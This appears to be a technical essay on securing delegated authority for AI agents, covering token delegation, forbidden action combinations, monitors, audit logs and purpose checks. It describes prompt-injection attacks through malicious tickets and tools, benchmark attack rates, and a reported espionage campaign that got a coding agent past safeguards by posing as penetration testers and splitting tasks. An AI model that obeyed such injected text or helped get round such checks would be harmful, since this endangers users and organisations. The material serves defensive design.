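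The ban makes each server get its own token but doesn't limit how much authority the token carries. A server could obey the ban and still obtain a token for unlimited refunds. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) notes that MCP's authorization rules don't standardize limits for each call, such as which combinations of permissions an agent may hold.

### Two OAuth proposals and an unsettled format

Token exchange is simplest when one identity provider issues every token. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant is for two applications that each have their own authorization server but use the same identity provider for logins. Suppose the refund service has its own authorization server, and Alice signs in to the orchestration layer through the retailer's identity provider.

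1. The orchestration layer sends proof of her login to the identity provider and asks for access to the refund service.
2. The identity provider checks the retailer's policy and returns a short-lived signed statement addressed to the refund service's authorization server.
3. The orchestration layer presents that statement to the authorization server.
4. The authorization server verifies it, applies its own rules and issues an access token for the refund service.

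The retailer can see and block such connections in one place, and Alice doesn't have to click through a consent page for each application. The signed statement doesn't grant access to the refund service by itself, so the service's authorization server still makes the final decision.

Transaction Tokens are for calls among services inside one organization. When the gateway accepts Alice's request, an internal token service issues a short-lived signed token that records her identity, the details of the request and a transaction number. Each internal service passes this token unchanged to the next, so a compromised service in the middle can't change $120 to $900 without invalidating the signature. Unlike a forwarded access token, its intended audience is the whole internal network from the start. The token doesn't prove who is calling, so each service still has to authenticate itself, perhaps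 with a SPIFFE certificate.

The IETF's OAuth working group has been developing both proposals as drafts. Transaction Tokens had not yet been published as a standard in April 2026, when *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) cited them alongside finished specifications. A retailer that adopts either proposal should expect to revise its code, since details can change until publication.

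McGuinness's main complaint is that the existing specifications don't represent an actor consistently across these kinds of tokens, so a chain could lose information when one format replaces another. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, June 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and check a chain over several exchanges. These differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose, which matters if the orchestration company doesn't want every downstream service to know its suppliers. Both documents are early drafts, so for now the retailer and the orchestration company have to agree on a format between themselves.

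### A rule that makes each token smaller

Suresh and Gao's AgentCap goes further than token exchange by specifying how authority must shrink. It is an authorization layer between an agent and its MCP tools. A wrapper intercepts each tool call the model proposes and sends it to a policy engine. If the policy allows the call, the engine issues a signed token for one agent, session, action and resource, with an expiry time and a limit on the number of calls. A gateway checks the token before releasing the call.

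An agent can delegate its token to another agent by signing a child token. If the parent has action a, resource r, budget b, expiry e and remaining depth d, the child's values must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The remaining depth is the number of further delegations allowed. It is a whole number that can't go below zero and must fall at every step, so a token with a depth of two can have at most two generations below it. A token's other limits also apply to every token below it, because no token can exceed its parent's limits.

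Suppose the orchestration layer has a token for three refund calls and delegates part of it:

| Holder | Calls | Expiry | Remaining depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration layer | 3 | 10:05 | 2 |
| Refund agent | 2 | 10:04 | 1 |
| Helper agent | 1 | 10:04 | 0 |

The helper can't delegate any further. If the refund agent tried to give the helper three calls or an expiry of 10:05, the gateway would reject the resulting token.

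The rule doesn't limit the total to three calls. The gateway checks the remaining budget on the token it receives, but Suresh and Gao don't say that delegating reduces the parent's budget. The orchestration layer could still make its own three calls, the refund agent two and the helper one, for a total of six.

Several children make this worse. If the orchestration layer gives three agents a token for three calls each, every child obeys the rule. Together with the parent they can make 12 calls, so at $120 each the possible refunds rise from $360 to $1,440. If every token has k children, down to a depth of d, the maximum is

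b(1 + k + k² + … + kᵈ)

With three calls and three children per token and a depth of two, the total is 39 calls. The rule doesn't limit k, the number of children per token. It limits the length of a chain and the size of each token, but not what all the tokens together allow.

The retailer could fix this by deducting each child's budget from the parent's. A parent with three calls could then give one call each to two agents and keep one for itself. But if an agent doesn't need its call, the others can't use it until the retailer returns it to the pool. Alternatively, the gateway could keep one counter for the original token and subtract every call that any descendant makes. This wastes no calls, but all copies of the gateway have to share the counter and update it in a single step. Reserving money in the order database, as the retailer already does, prevents overpayment on any one order but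 not a series of refunds on different orders.

The rule also requires the resource to stay the same, so an orchestration layer with authority over all orders can't use it to give the refund agent authority over order 7731 alone. The orchestration layer would have to get a separate, narrower token from the policy engine.

### How AgentCap performed

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another set of simulated prompt-injection attacks. The last column shows the drop, in percentage points, in the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

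| Benchmark | Model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Fall in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 5.9 points |

These are good results, although each comes from a single run. Suresh and Gao froze the policies before testing, but they could see the benchmark's list of user tasks while writing them. A retailer has no complete list of what its staff will ask for. Some of the remaining attacks worked because the policy did not protect an argument or label an untrusted field.

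The benchmarks mainly test how well AgentCap controls an agent's tool calls and provide little evidence about delegation. The evidence on delegation comes from small controlled scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Suresh and Gao report no test of the total budget across several children. They also leave delegation between independently run organizations to future work, but the retailer needs it for the orchestration company.

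AgentCap's default trust scoring could block legitimate payments. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and a refused call or other anomaly cuts the score by 30%. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a single refusal would lower the score to 0.56 and block payments until the agent had completed 79 normal calls. A customer who provoked one refusal with a malicious ticket could stop Alice's refunds for much of the day.

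### Permitted actions that do harm together

Limiting the permissions each token grants doesn't prevent an agent from combining two of them. Liu and colleagues give an example of skills that are harmful only when used in sequence. If the refund agent may both read customer records and send email outside the company, a gateway that checks each call separately would let it send the records to an attacker.

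Muruaga's Bounded Agents adds a list of forbidden combinations. Infrastructure outside the model records which types of action have occurred in a session. If the list forbids the pair "read confidential data" and "send externally", the agent can do either one in a session, but not both. An attacker might get around this rule by copying the data into an ordinary file and sending that file through an internal channel, so the design can also forbid longer sequences, such as read, write, send internally.

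Muruaga proves that an agent can't reach a forbidden outcome through any series of approved actions if three conditions hold. For each forbidden outcome, the gateway's list of prohibited action pairs must include at least one pair that the outcome requires. The list must also stay fixed during the session, and the gateway must approve actions one at a time. The proof is simple, because the gateway refuses any action that would complete a listed pair, but writing a complete list is harder. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list for InjecAgent, the success rate of data-stealing attacks rose from zero to 39.9%.

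The ban applies to types of action, whether or not any data passes from one to the other. An agent that reads Alice's customer record and then emails her a receipt has done nothing wrong, but the ban still covers it because the agent has read confidential data and sent something externally. The operator can make an exception before the session starts, but an exception for receipts also permits a malicious email of the same type. An attacker can also avoid the ban by reading in one session and sending in another, because the history restarts with each session.

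When one agent passes work to another, the infrastructure gives the second agent access only to the resources, actions and types of data that both the first agent's scope and the second agent's role allow. It then merges their lists of forbidden combinations. Unlike AgentCap's rule, this rule can narrow "all orders" to order 7731.

Bounded Agents also has a budget for potential damage, which it calls the blast radius. Each resource has a rating between 0 and 1, and an agent can reach a resource only if the rating fits within its remaining budget. Suppose the orchestration layer has a limit of 1.0 and has used 0.4, leaving 0.6. The refund agent inherits the 0.4 as already used, so with a limit of 0.8 it has 0.4 left. The orchestration layer can reach a database rated 0.5, but the refund agent can't. Muruaga proves that this reach can never grow along a chain, but the proof doesn't cover siblings.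 Two agents that branch off at the same moment both start with 0.4 used, and the theorem doesn't require what one uses to count against the other, as it would with a counter shared by the whole session.

To test the design without relying on a model's ability to resist attacks, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. This produced 609 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo.

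| Attack | Success without Bounded Agents | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The inserted call makes this a demanding test of the gateway, although a real attacker could spread an attack over many turns or adapt to refusals. The gateway did much worse against single harmful actions. On InjecAgent, 60.4% of direct-harm attacks still succeeded because they needed only one action within the agent's scope. No list of forbidden combinations will stop this kind of attack, such as a customer talking the agent into refunding an ineligible order.

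The agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks. Its completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused all those actions. On the banking tasks, refusing them lowered the rate from 68.8% to 50.0%. Muruaga also ran 99 delegation scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and all had the expected outcome. These scenarios test whether the program follows its specification, but Muruaga designed them, and no outside team has attacked the system.

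### Cutting off one branch

AgentCap and Bounded Agents both limit what an agent receives at the start. An operator must also decide how to respond when something goes wrong during the task. If the refund agent reads a malicious ticket at 10:02, its token is still valid, and so are the tokens of any agents it has already called. Shutting down everything connected to Alice would also stop the shipping agent, which may have nothing to do with the ticket.

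*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) distinguishes between the authority an agent received and the authority it may use now. The authority it may use now can shrink when a security monitor reports a problem, but it can never exceed what the agent received. Each request is tied to one path of delegation, and a report affects only the paths and actions that the operator's policy connects to it.

Suppose the orchestration layer has given work to the refund agent and the shipping agent. After the malicious ticket, the policy could put the refund branch into a restricted mode that Khan and Syed call jail. The refund agent could still read the order but couldn't issue refunds or delegate further. The orchestration layer would lose the right to act on that branch's results, while its work with the shipping agent continued. If the orchestration layer itself were compromised, the policy could restrict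 both branches, because both depend on it. The gateway refuses an action when a security report that the policy requires is missing or out of date.

Jail mode changes permissions but doesn't isolate a running program, since isolation requires a sandbox. It also can't undo what the branch did earlier. If the refund agent had already copied the attacker's instructions into notes that the shipping agent reads, the attack could spread to the shipping agent's branch while that branch's permissions still looked clean. Someone has to detect the spread and report it as a new event.

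Khan and Syed have not tested the design. They prove a few properties of their rules and work through examples by hand. They say a fair test would compare the design with a well-configured system that already takes the delegation chain into account. Restricting one branch is sensible, but nobody has measured how quickly it works or how often it blocks the wrong branch.

### What the three designs trust

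| Design | Components it trusts | Evidence on delegation |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | Policy engine, MCP wrapper, gateway, keys, network transport; correct policies and labels | Nine attempted abuses, all blocked |
| Bounded Agents | Identity provider, policy decision point, gateway, signed policy, approval service, audit store | 99 scenarios by the designer, all as expected |
| Agent-ZTA | Identity and delegation records, policy, decision and enforcement components; usable security reports from outside | Worked examples only |

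All three designs keep the model outside the trusted computing base, but they fail if an agent can reach the payment service without going through the gateway. They also depend on someone writing correct policies, which is hard to verify, and a diagram of the design can easily omit this dependency.

In the retailer's case, AgentCap's wrapper would naturally sit next to the agent, because it forms the agent's tool interface. But if the orchestration company ran the wrapper on its own servers, the retailer would be trusting software outside its boundary. Bounded Agents fits better because Muruaga assumes that an attacker may fully control any one agent, tool server or orchestrator, and puts every check in infrastructure that the operator runs.

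### A misleading log with no false entries

A chain of delegation also determines what an investigator can learn afterwards. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, illustrates this with an invented company.

A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and sends carefully worded requests that make the agent change contracts and approve payments. The logs attribute each action to a trusted agent with permission to perform it, so the actions look legitimate and the attack takes longer to detect.

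The warehouse employee's refund could leave an equally harmless-looking record: "10:03, refund agent, $120, order 7731, allowed." The entry is accurate but doesn't show who made the request. If the gateway had also recorded the delegation, the entry would name the warehouse employee, and anyone who compared it with the staff list would notice the problem.

Recording the chain helps less when an attacker works through a compromised tool, as in the guidance. If the order-lookup tool misled the agent while it was working for Alice, the log would correctly list Alice, the orchestration layer and the refund agent. To find the cause, the retailer also needs a record of what the agent read before it made the call. If the audit store holds the identifiers of the ticket and the tool results, an investigator who learns that the lookup tool was compromised at 09:30 can find every later refund that relied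 on it.

The six agencies recommend a unified log of exchanges between agents, a record of every grant in a delegation chain, and an explicit expiry for each delegation. They also advise keeping agents in environments where they can't write to the logs. In another of their scenarios, even closer to the retailer's situation, an agent that sorts support tickets keeps using permissions that the system checked only at startup, and an attacker moves from that agent to the ones that handle billing and refunds. Rechecking each call at the gateway would block reuse of those old permissions.

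These scenarios explain risks but don't show how often they occur. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners nevertheless recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading of that advice might rule out the refund agent. A retailer that goes ahead has to argue that a $200 limit and a check on every order make the work low-risk. That argument is much weaker if ten agents can each spend the same budget.

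## Checking what the request says it is for

A complete delegation chain shows the retailer who asked for the $120 and which programs passed the request along, but not why. The caller can give a reason in a purpose claim, a statement of what it will use the data or action for, such as "refund for a damaged order".

Identity and scope are easier to verify than purpose because the evidence for them exists when the request arrives. The gateway checks a signature against a key and compares $120 with a limit. A purpose is partly an intention, which no database records, and partly a promise about later conduct. Even if Alice's request is honest at 10:03, somebody can copy the customer's address into a marketing list that afternoon.

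Signing a request's stated purpose doesn't help much, since a signed purpose can be as false as a signed job title. Neither the signature nor the declared-intent field in AgentCap binds anyone to act on that purpose.

### Five checks on a purpose claim

A free-text reason in a request is data only. A purpose chosen from a list can do more, as long as the gateway uses it to narrow what a request may do and never to widen it. Five checks make such a claim useful:

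1. A fixed list of purposes. The gateway accepts a few codes, such as "damaged-order refund", and refuses everything else. Each claim then has one meaning that a program can test, and a persuasive paragraph has no effect. A liar can read the list too, so this check can't establish that a claim is true.
2. A rule on who may assert each purpose. Support staff may claim a damaged-order refund through the refund agent, but warehouse staff may not. This stops callers from using purposes that have nothing to do with their work. It doesn't stop an authorized employee who lies.
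3. A mapping from each purpose to the data and actions it permits. This caps what a caller can gain from a false claim, even one that nobody detects.
4. A comparison with facts the retailer holds independently. If the claim is true, certain records should exist, such as an open ticket. Finding them shows that the claim is consistent with the records, though a false claim can be consistent with them as well.
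5. A review of later use. This is the only check that looks at what the caller actually did. It comes after the money or data has gone, and it covers only the systems that the retailer can observe.

The second and third checks fit in one table, which the retailer keeps with its other rules.

| Purpose | Who may assert it | Data | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged-order refund | Support staff, through the refund agent | One order, its ticket and its payment | Refund up to the amount paid |
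| Delivery | Shipping agent | Name and address on one order | Create one label |
| Recall notice | Product safety team | Email addresses of one product's buyers | Send one approved message |

Alice's request has the purpose "damaged-order refund", which is on the list and is one she may assert. The mapping permits a refund on one order. The gateway then confirms that the ticket is open and concerns order 7731, that the carrier has delivered the order, and that $120 does not exceed what the customer paid minus any earlier refunds. If the parcel were still in the warehouse, the gateway would refuse the request, because the customer could not have received it damaged.

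If the agent sends the same purpose with a request to export all customer addresses, the first two checks pass again. The third fails because a damaged-order refund permits access to one order and no exports. Even a genuine ticket wouldn't change that, so the gateway refuses without looking at the ticket or needing proof that the caller lied.

The checks on Alice's request don't show that the order was damaged. The customer wrote the ticket and took any photograph attached to it. A warehouse inspection record for the returned parcel is better evidence because the customer can't write it, but the retailer has to pay for the return. For $120, the retailer may reasonably take the customer's word and later review anyone who reports five damaged orders in two months.

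A dishonest caller will claim whichever purpose gets it the most. If P(c) is the set of purposes that caller c may assert, and M(p) is what purpose p permits, then before any comparison with the facts the mapping leaves open

R(c) = the union of M(p) for every p in P(c)

The limits on the user, agent and task still apply. But if the retailer also lets the refund agent give "recall notice" as a purpose, a malicious ticket might get the agent to request the email address of everyone who bought a product. Adding a purpose to an agent's list should therefore get the same review as adding a permission.

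### Purpose in databases and in law

Most of these checks are more than twenty years old. *Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed that databases should be responsible for the privacy of the data they hold. In the proposed design, the database stores a purpose with each kind of personal data, along with who may use the data for that purpose and how long it may be kept. Users must give a purpose with every query. Before running the query, the database checks whether the user may query for that purpose and whether the purpose covers the fields requested. It also hides the records of people who did not agree to that use. Another component compares the query with what the same user normally requests for the same purpose, so it could detect when a support employee who usually opens one order at a time requests 50,000.

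Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, worked out the matching rule. Purposes form a tree, with general ones at the top. Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes, A, and a set of prohibited ones, D. The system grants access for a stated purpose p only if

- p is in A or lies below a member of A, and
- p is not in D and lies neither above nor below a member of D.

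Suppose "any business use" is at the top of the retailer's tree. Below it are "refunds" and "marketing", and below marketing are "our own offers" and "partners' offers". A customer allows any business use of her address but prohibits partners' offers. A request for refunds passes, and so does one for the retailer's own offers. A request that gives only "marketing" or "any business use" fails, because both include the use she prohibited. Callers therefore have to give a purpose specific enough to exclude every prohibited use.

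Byun and colleagues also considered how to determine a request's purpose. If users simply state it, the system depends on their honesty, so the design checks whether each user's role permits the stated purpose. Alternatively, an administrator can register a purpose for each program. That works for a program that does one job, but a complex program may use data for several purposes, and a general-purpose agent is an extreme case. The refund tool does only one job, so the retailer can register a purpose for it and ignore the purpose the agent states wherever the tool makes the purpose obvious.

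European law imposes a similar rule on organizations. Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars later processing that is incompatible with those purposes. Lawyers call this purpose limitation. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection and the possible consequences for the person. The regulation treats research, archiving in the public interest and statistics as compatible, subject to safeguards.

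If the retailer collected addresses for delivery, selling them to a marketing company would probably break this rule, even if every employee involved had a valid login. A person has to judge compatibility, because a gateway can't weigh those factors for each request. The retailer's lawyers can decide once that using a delivery address to send a replacement is compatible, and programmers can put the answer in the table.

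### Spies who said they were testers

In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations and broken into a small number of them. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

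The operators told the model that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests, and they split the attack into small technical tasks that looked routine on their own. Penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses, is a legitimate business. The operators' claim was false because they did not have the owners' permission, but much of the work is the same with or without it.

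A fixed list of permitted purposes wouldn't have stopped the operators, because it would have included penetration testing. A useful check would have compared their claim with evidence from each target. A genuine tester has written permission that names the systems and the dates. Somebody could confirm that permission through contact details obtained independently, or ask the system's owner to publish a code on its website. The model had only the operators' account, and asking them more questions would not have provided independent evidence.

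Anthropic eventually caught the campaign through the fifth kind of check. It writes that the sustained activity triggered detection, and that it then investigated for ten days, closed accounts and notified affected organizations. By then some of the intrusions had succeeded. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic's account lacked the technical indicators they needed to check it. The weakness it describes is still plausible, because some models in Leong's tests readily accepted a planted claim of authority.

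### Medical records requested for treatment

Hospitals in the United States exchange patient records through national frameworks such as Carequality and the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA). A doctor treating a new patient can request that patient's history from hospitals that have never dealt with the doctor. The requester states a purpose, usually treatment. The law firm King & Spalding explains that the frameworks leave vetting and monitoring of access to the companies that connect members to them, which must ensure that requests have a medical purpose.

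On January 13, 2026, Epic, a large vendor of health-record software, and four healthcare organizations sued one of those companies, Health Gorilla, along with several other companies and individuals, in a federal court in California. According to Epic (2026), the defendants requested records, saying they were for treatment, and then took them for other uses, such as marketing them to lawyers seeking clients for mass lawsuits. They allegedly took nearly 300,000 records from Epic's customers alone.

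If the allegations are true, the requesters faked both the purpose and the evidence for it. The plaintiffs describe shell companies, fictitious websites and sham provider numbers, which would get an impostor past a rule that only healthcare providers may claim treatment as their purpose. They also allege that the defendants inserted junk documents into patients' records to make it look as if they were treating them. A checker who searched the records for signs of care would find documents the requester had written, just as a retailer that relies on the ticket is reading the customer's own words.

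Volume is harder to disguise. TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* reports the allegation that RavillaMed, a company offering chronic care management, took more than 17,000 records in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October, while sending far fewer back. Normally, a practice that treats patients produces its own records. The imbalance is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove fraud, and someone could notice it only after thousands of records had been shared.

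The defendants deny wrongdoing, with one partial exception. Health Gorilla (2026) categorically rejected the allegations and said it had suspended the connections in question as soon as it learned of the concerns. It later asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the plaintiffs had skipped the frameworks' own dispute process. Fierce Healthcare's *Health Gorilla urges court to toss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems* quotes the company's argument that the complaint shows at most that Health Gorilla "should have been more suspicious", which would be negligence, not fraud. LlamaLab (2026), another defendant, said it helps patients and their legal teams obtain records lawfully and isn't a member of either framework.

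The exception is GuardDog Telehealth, which agreed to a judgment in March. It admitted that its planned care services "did not happen" and that its business was requesting records, summarizing them and giving them to law firms. Healthcare Innovation's *In Stipulated Judgment, GuardDog Telehealth Admits Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* (2026) quotes the filing as saying GuardDog obtained the records "by asserting a treatment purpose". The judgment permanently bars it from both frameworks and requires it to delete the records within a week. GuardDog also admitted that its predecessor had supplied law firms from 2022 to 2024, so by its own account the practice went on for years before anyone stopped it.

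Even this admission is unclear. GuardDog said in the judgment that it had believed the practice was allowed and that Health Gorilla knew about it. Health Gorilla replied that GuardDog never claimed to have told it of any use other than treatment. Days later the two companies issued a joint statement, in which GuardDog's co-owner said that the patients had signed authorizations and that the purpose was to assist in their treatment, whether or not they had hired a law firm. Health API Guy points out in *Epic v. Health Gorilla* that GuardDog's admissions don't bind the other defendants, though the plaintiffs could use them as evidence.

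The joint statement shows a weakness in any system with a single purpose field. A company could request a record both to advise a patient and to help the patient's lawyer, and "treatment" would then be true but incomplete. A patient's authorization is evidence of consent, but not that anyone is providing treatment. The retailer could guard against incomplete purposes by requiring callers to list every intended use and recipient, and by refusing the request if any is outside the mapping. A caller could still leave one out, but its list would then be a specific false statement, which is easier to act on later.

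Epic has since dropped its claims against SelfRx, which it had accused of retrieving more than 100,000 records. In *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*, Olsen (2026) reports that SelfRx says it doesn't know who took them. If so, the identity checks had failed before the requests' stated purpose became relevant. The Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla* lists the case as pending and the injunction against GuardDog as granted. It records no finding that Health Gorilla is liable.

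The retailer depends on its orchestration company much as the hospitals depend on Health Gorilla. The retailer's contract with the company should specify who vets the purposes of the company's other clients, what evidence the company keeps, and how quickly it must cut off a client under suspicion. Otherwise the two may end up arguing in court over how suspicious the company should have been.

### Verified access for security work

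AI developers face the penetration tester's problem every day. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, it gave the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code. The answer can help the user repair the code or break into a system that runs it. A developer that refuses all such requests to avoid helping attackers also fails the defenders.

At launch, OpenAI's program moved part of the decision from the conversation to the account. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could request access for a team through their OpenAI representative. Researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only program. Verified users still had to follow the usage policies, which prohibit unauthorized testing and stealing data, and automated monitoring continued. Anthropic opened a Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 for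 professionals who do vulnerability research, penetration testing and red-teaming (simulated attacks that test an organization's defenses).

These programs mostly strengthen the rule on who may state a request's purpose. A verified name makes it harder for a banned user to return under a different name, and it gives investigators somewhere to start. An employer's confirmation shows that security work is part of the person's job.

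Checking who a user is doesn't verify the purpose of a particular request. Confirming that someone is a professional tester doesn't show that the system's owner agreed to the test. A dishonest employee can pass the same check, and so can a thief who takes over a verified account. A state-backed group could set up a real company with real staff to pass it. The developer also can't see whether a user reports a newly found flaw to the software's maker or sells it.

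For tests on live systems, developers could also require permission from the target's owner and have the tool refuse any address the permission doesn't cover. Even a tester who lied about the purpose could then reach only systems whose owners had agreed. This doesn't work for someone who studies a downloaded program on a laptop, since no live system is involved and often nobody has to give permission. In that case, developers can only limit the help or review its use afterwards.

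### What the checking costs

When most people are honest, even a low rate of false refusals can affect many customers. Suppose the retailer gets 1,000 damage claims a day, ten of them false. A check that catches eight of the ten but also rejects 2% of the honest claims saves $960 and turns away about 20 customers with broken goods. A rejection should therefore usually lead to a closer look by Alice, not a final refusal. However, the gateway can refuse the address export outright, because no honest damage claim ever needs it.

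Verification is worth more trouble when a wrong decision could do more harm. Wrongly refusing a refund wastes some of a customer's time, but wrongly refusing a security request may leave a hospital's software unpatched, and wrongly granting one may help someone attack it. However, verification favors people with an employer and accepted documents, and an independent researcher who does equally good work may have neither. Developers should offer such people another way to qualify, perhaps through a record of flaws they have responsibly reported, and a person to appeal to.

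The organization that checks purposes also gains power over its competitors. Health Gorilla and LlamaLab both accuse Epic of using privacy to protect its market position. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit* reports that a judge let monopolization claims against Epic proceed in a separate case brought by Particle Health. Epic says the court also found Carequality's measures against Particle entirely reasonable. An AI developer that sells security products could face the same suspicion if it decided which security firms may use its most permissive models. Publishing its criteria and allowing outside appeals would help address that concern.

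Keeping evidence also creates risks. Copies of passports, client contracts and lists of systems under test would be valuable to a thief. In Europe, the personal data among them also falls under the same purpose limitation rule, so a developer that collects a passport to verify a tester can't simply reuse it to train a face-recognition system. Often the developer needs to keep only the result, such as "identity confirmed on March 3", with the name of whoever confirmed it and a date for the next check. Similarly, once Alice has looked at a customer's photograph of a broken lamp, the retailer needs to record her decision and the ticket number in the audit store, but it can delete the photograph when the period for disputes ends.

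## Placing the enforcement components together or apart

The gateway, the policy decision point and the refund tool also rely on one another, and how much proof each needs depends partly on where they run.

Co-location means running enforcement components in the same process, on the same host, on the same private network or in the same administrative domain (the systems that one organization controls under one set of rules). Two components in one process also share the host and the network, and normally the administrators. The closer together they are, the more their designers tend to leave unchecked. These are the usual assumptions, which few teams write down:

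| Assumption about | Same process | Same host | Same private network | Same administrative domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message authenticity | A function call comes from the operator's own code | A local connection comes from a trusted program | Only the expected machines can connect | A message from a company system has the company's approval |
| Secrecy | No other code reads the memory | The operating system keeps programs apart | Nobody reads the traffic | Staff who can see the data may see it |
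| Bypass paths | All code calls the check | Local programs can't reach the tool directly | The only route to the tool is through the gateway | No team has opened another route |
| Shared failure | One crash or takeover affects everything | The host rarely fails | The network rarely fails | Administrator accounts and suppliers are safe |
| Clocks | One clock | One clock | Clocks differ by seconds at most | All sites follow the same time source |
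| Policy versions | One copy in memory | Every program has reloaded the rules | Copies lag by seconds | Teams agree on which version applies |
| Operators | Whoever ships the program is careful | Whoever administers the machine is honest | Network staff know what depends on them | Everyone follows the same rules |

### One process

The retailer could build its refund rules into the gateway program, so that asking for a decision is a function call, which nobody can intercept on a network. The weakness is that any other code in the process can generally read and change the same memory.

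In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) built a prototype in which AI agents configure network routers. Each agent is responsible for one router, and a wrapper around its tools rejects commands for any other. After a change, a broker collects readings from the routers and a gate determines whether the change worked. The wrappers are ordinary code inside the process, without operating-system isolation or cryptographic permits.

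Zhang and colleagues note that the prototype can't detect a change that bypasses the wrappers, that a compromised broker or gate could approve a change that failed, and that a compromised router could report a plausible but false state. In tests, the gate rejected all 27 sets of readings that came from the wrong router, had been swapped or were out of date, while a comparison method that checked only the readings' content accepted them all. But the broker was never compromised in these tests, so they don't show what happens when an attacker controls part of the process.

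In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) do not automatically trust components that share a process, since a plug-in can manipulate memory or skip an interface. For high-assurance systems, they suggest separate processes or sandboxes, with small signed contracts between the parts. Their proposed architecture has not been evaluated at large scale, but this part of it follows from how processes work.

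LiteLLM is a software library that many programs use to call models from different companies. In March 2026, attackers reportedly published malicious versions of it that collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. Such an attack breaks the assumption that code inside the process does only what the operator intended. If the refund gateway had loaded one of these versions, the malicious code could have taken the payment key, and the ten identity checks would not have stopped it because it was already running inside the gateway. The gateway should load few libraries, fix each one to an exact version and leave model calls to a different process.

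### One host

If the gateway and the policy decision point are separate programs on one machine, the operating system keeps their memory apart. Each program can also use the operating system to check which user account a local caller runs under. But anyone who takes over the operating system controls both programs. Containers that share an operating-system kernel also belong in this category, even though a diagram may show them as separate boxes.

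A local connection doesn't prove that the sender is trusted, though it is commonly treated as proof. OpenClaw, the agent platform from Okta's tests, reportedly exempted connections from its own machine from some of the checks it applied to others. Outsiders can use such connections too. A web page can cause the owner's browser to open one, and if a proxy on the machine forwards outside traffic, all of that traffic looks local. Rose and colleagues' rule about network location therefore applies even within a single computer, and the policy decision point should require a credential from local callers as well.

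Operators who run OpenClaw or LiteLLM should take the affected versions from the maintainers' own advisories.

### One private network

*Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (Fenoglio and Treleaven, 2026) describes a system for organizations that want to compute on each other's data without handing it over. The prototype simulates hospitals training a model together, using images of handwritten digits instead of medical scans. A web server at the edge completes the mutual TLS connection and checks which certificates may use each route. It then forwards the verified identity to the application, which relies on it.

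This division of labor is sensible because the application doesn't have to handle certificates, but it is safe only if the edge server alone can set the identity field. A program on the private network that could connect directly to the application could write any name into the field. The application therefore has to refuse connections from everything except the edge server, and the edge server has to delete any copy of the field that arrives from outside.

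Besides the forwarded name, the prototype requires a request for computation to include a signed token and proof that the caller holds the matching key. In one test, the verifier must refuse an intruder who presents a genuine token with the wrong key. However, the prototype issues those tokens based on an administrator's certificate. Someone who could forge the administrator's forwarded identity might obtain a genuine token, which the later checks would accept.

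The website framework Next.js had a related flaw, CVE-2025-29927, made public in March 2025. Many sites used its middleware, code that runs before a request reaches a page, to check whether a visitor had logged in. The framework marked its own internal requests with a header so that the middleware wouldn't run on them endlessly. But it also accepted that header from outside, so a visitor could send it and skip the login check. The retailer's gateway should remove from incoming requests every header that the internal components use among themselves, and add them again only after its own checks.

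### One administrative domain

Components in different data centers may still share administrators, an identity provider and suppliers. This arrangement assumes that whoever changes one component knows what the others rely on, and that assumption can fail without an attacker. For example, a network engineer might open a temporary route to the refund tool for a test and forget to close it. Requests sent over that route would bypass the gateway, which would keep working normally for all other requests.

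Sites can also have different versions of the current rules. Sharma and Shah note that withdrawals of authority and delegation records can lag between regions, and they ask each deployment to specify which data must be the same everywhere and which may catch up later. For the retailer, a freeze on refunds should be the same everywhere. If one region applies it at 10:02 and another at 10:07, an attacker can exploit the slower region during those five minutes.

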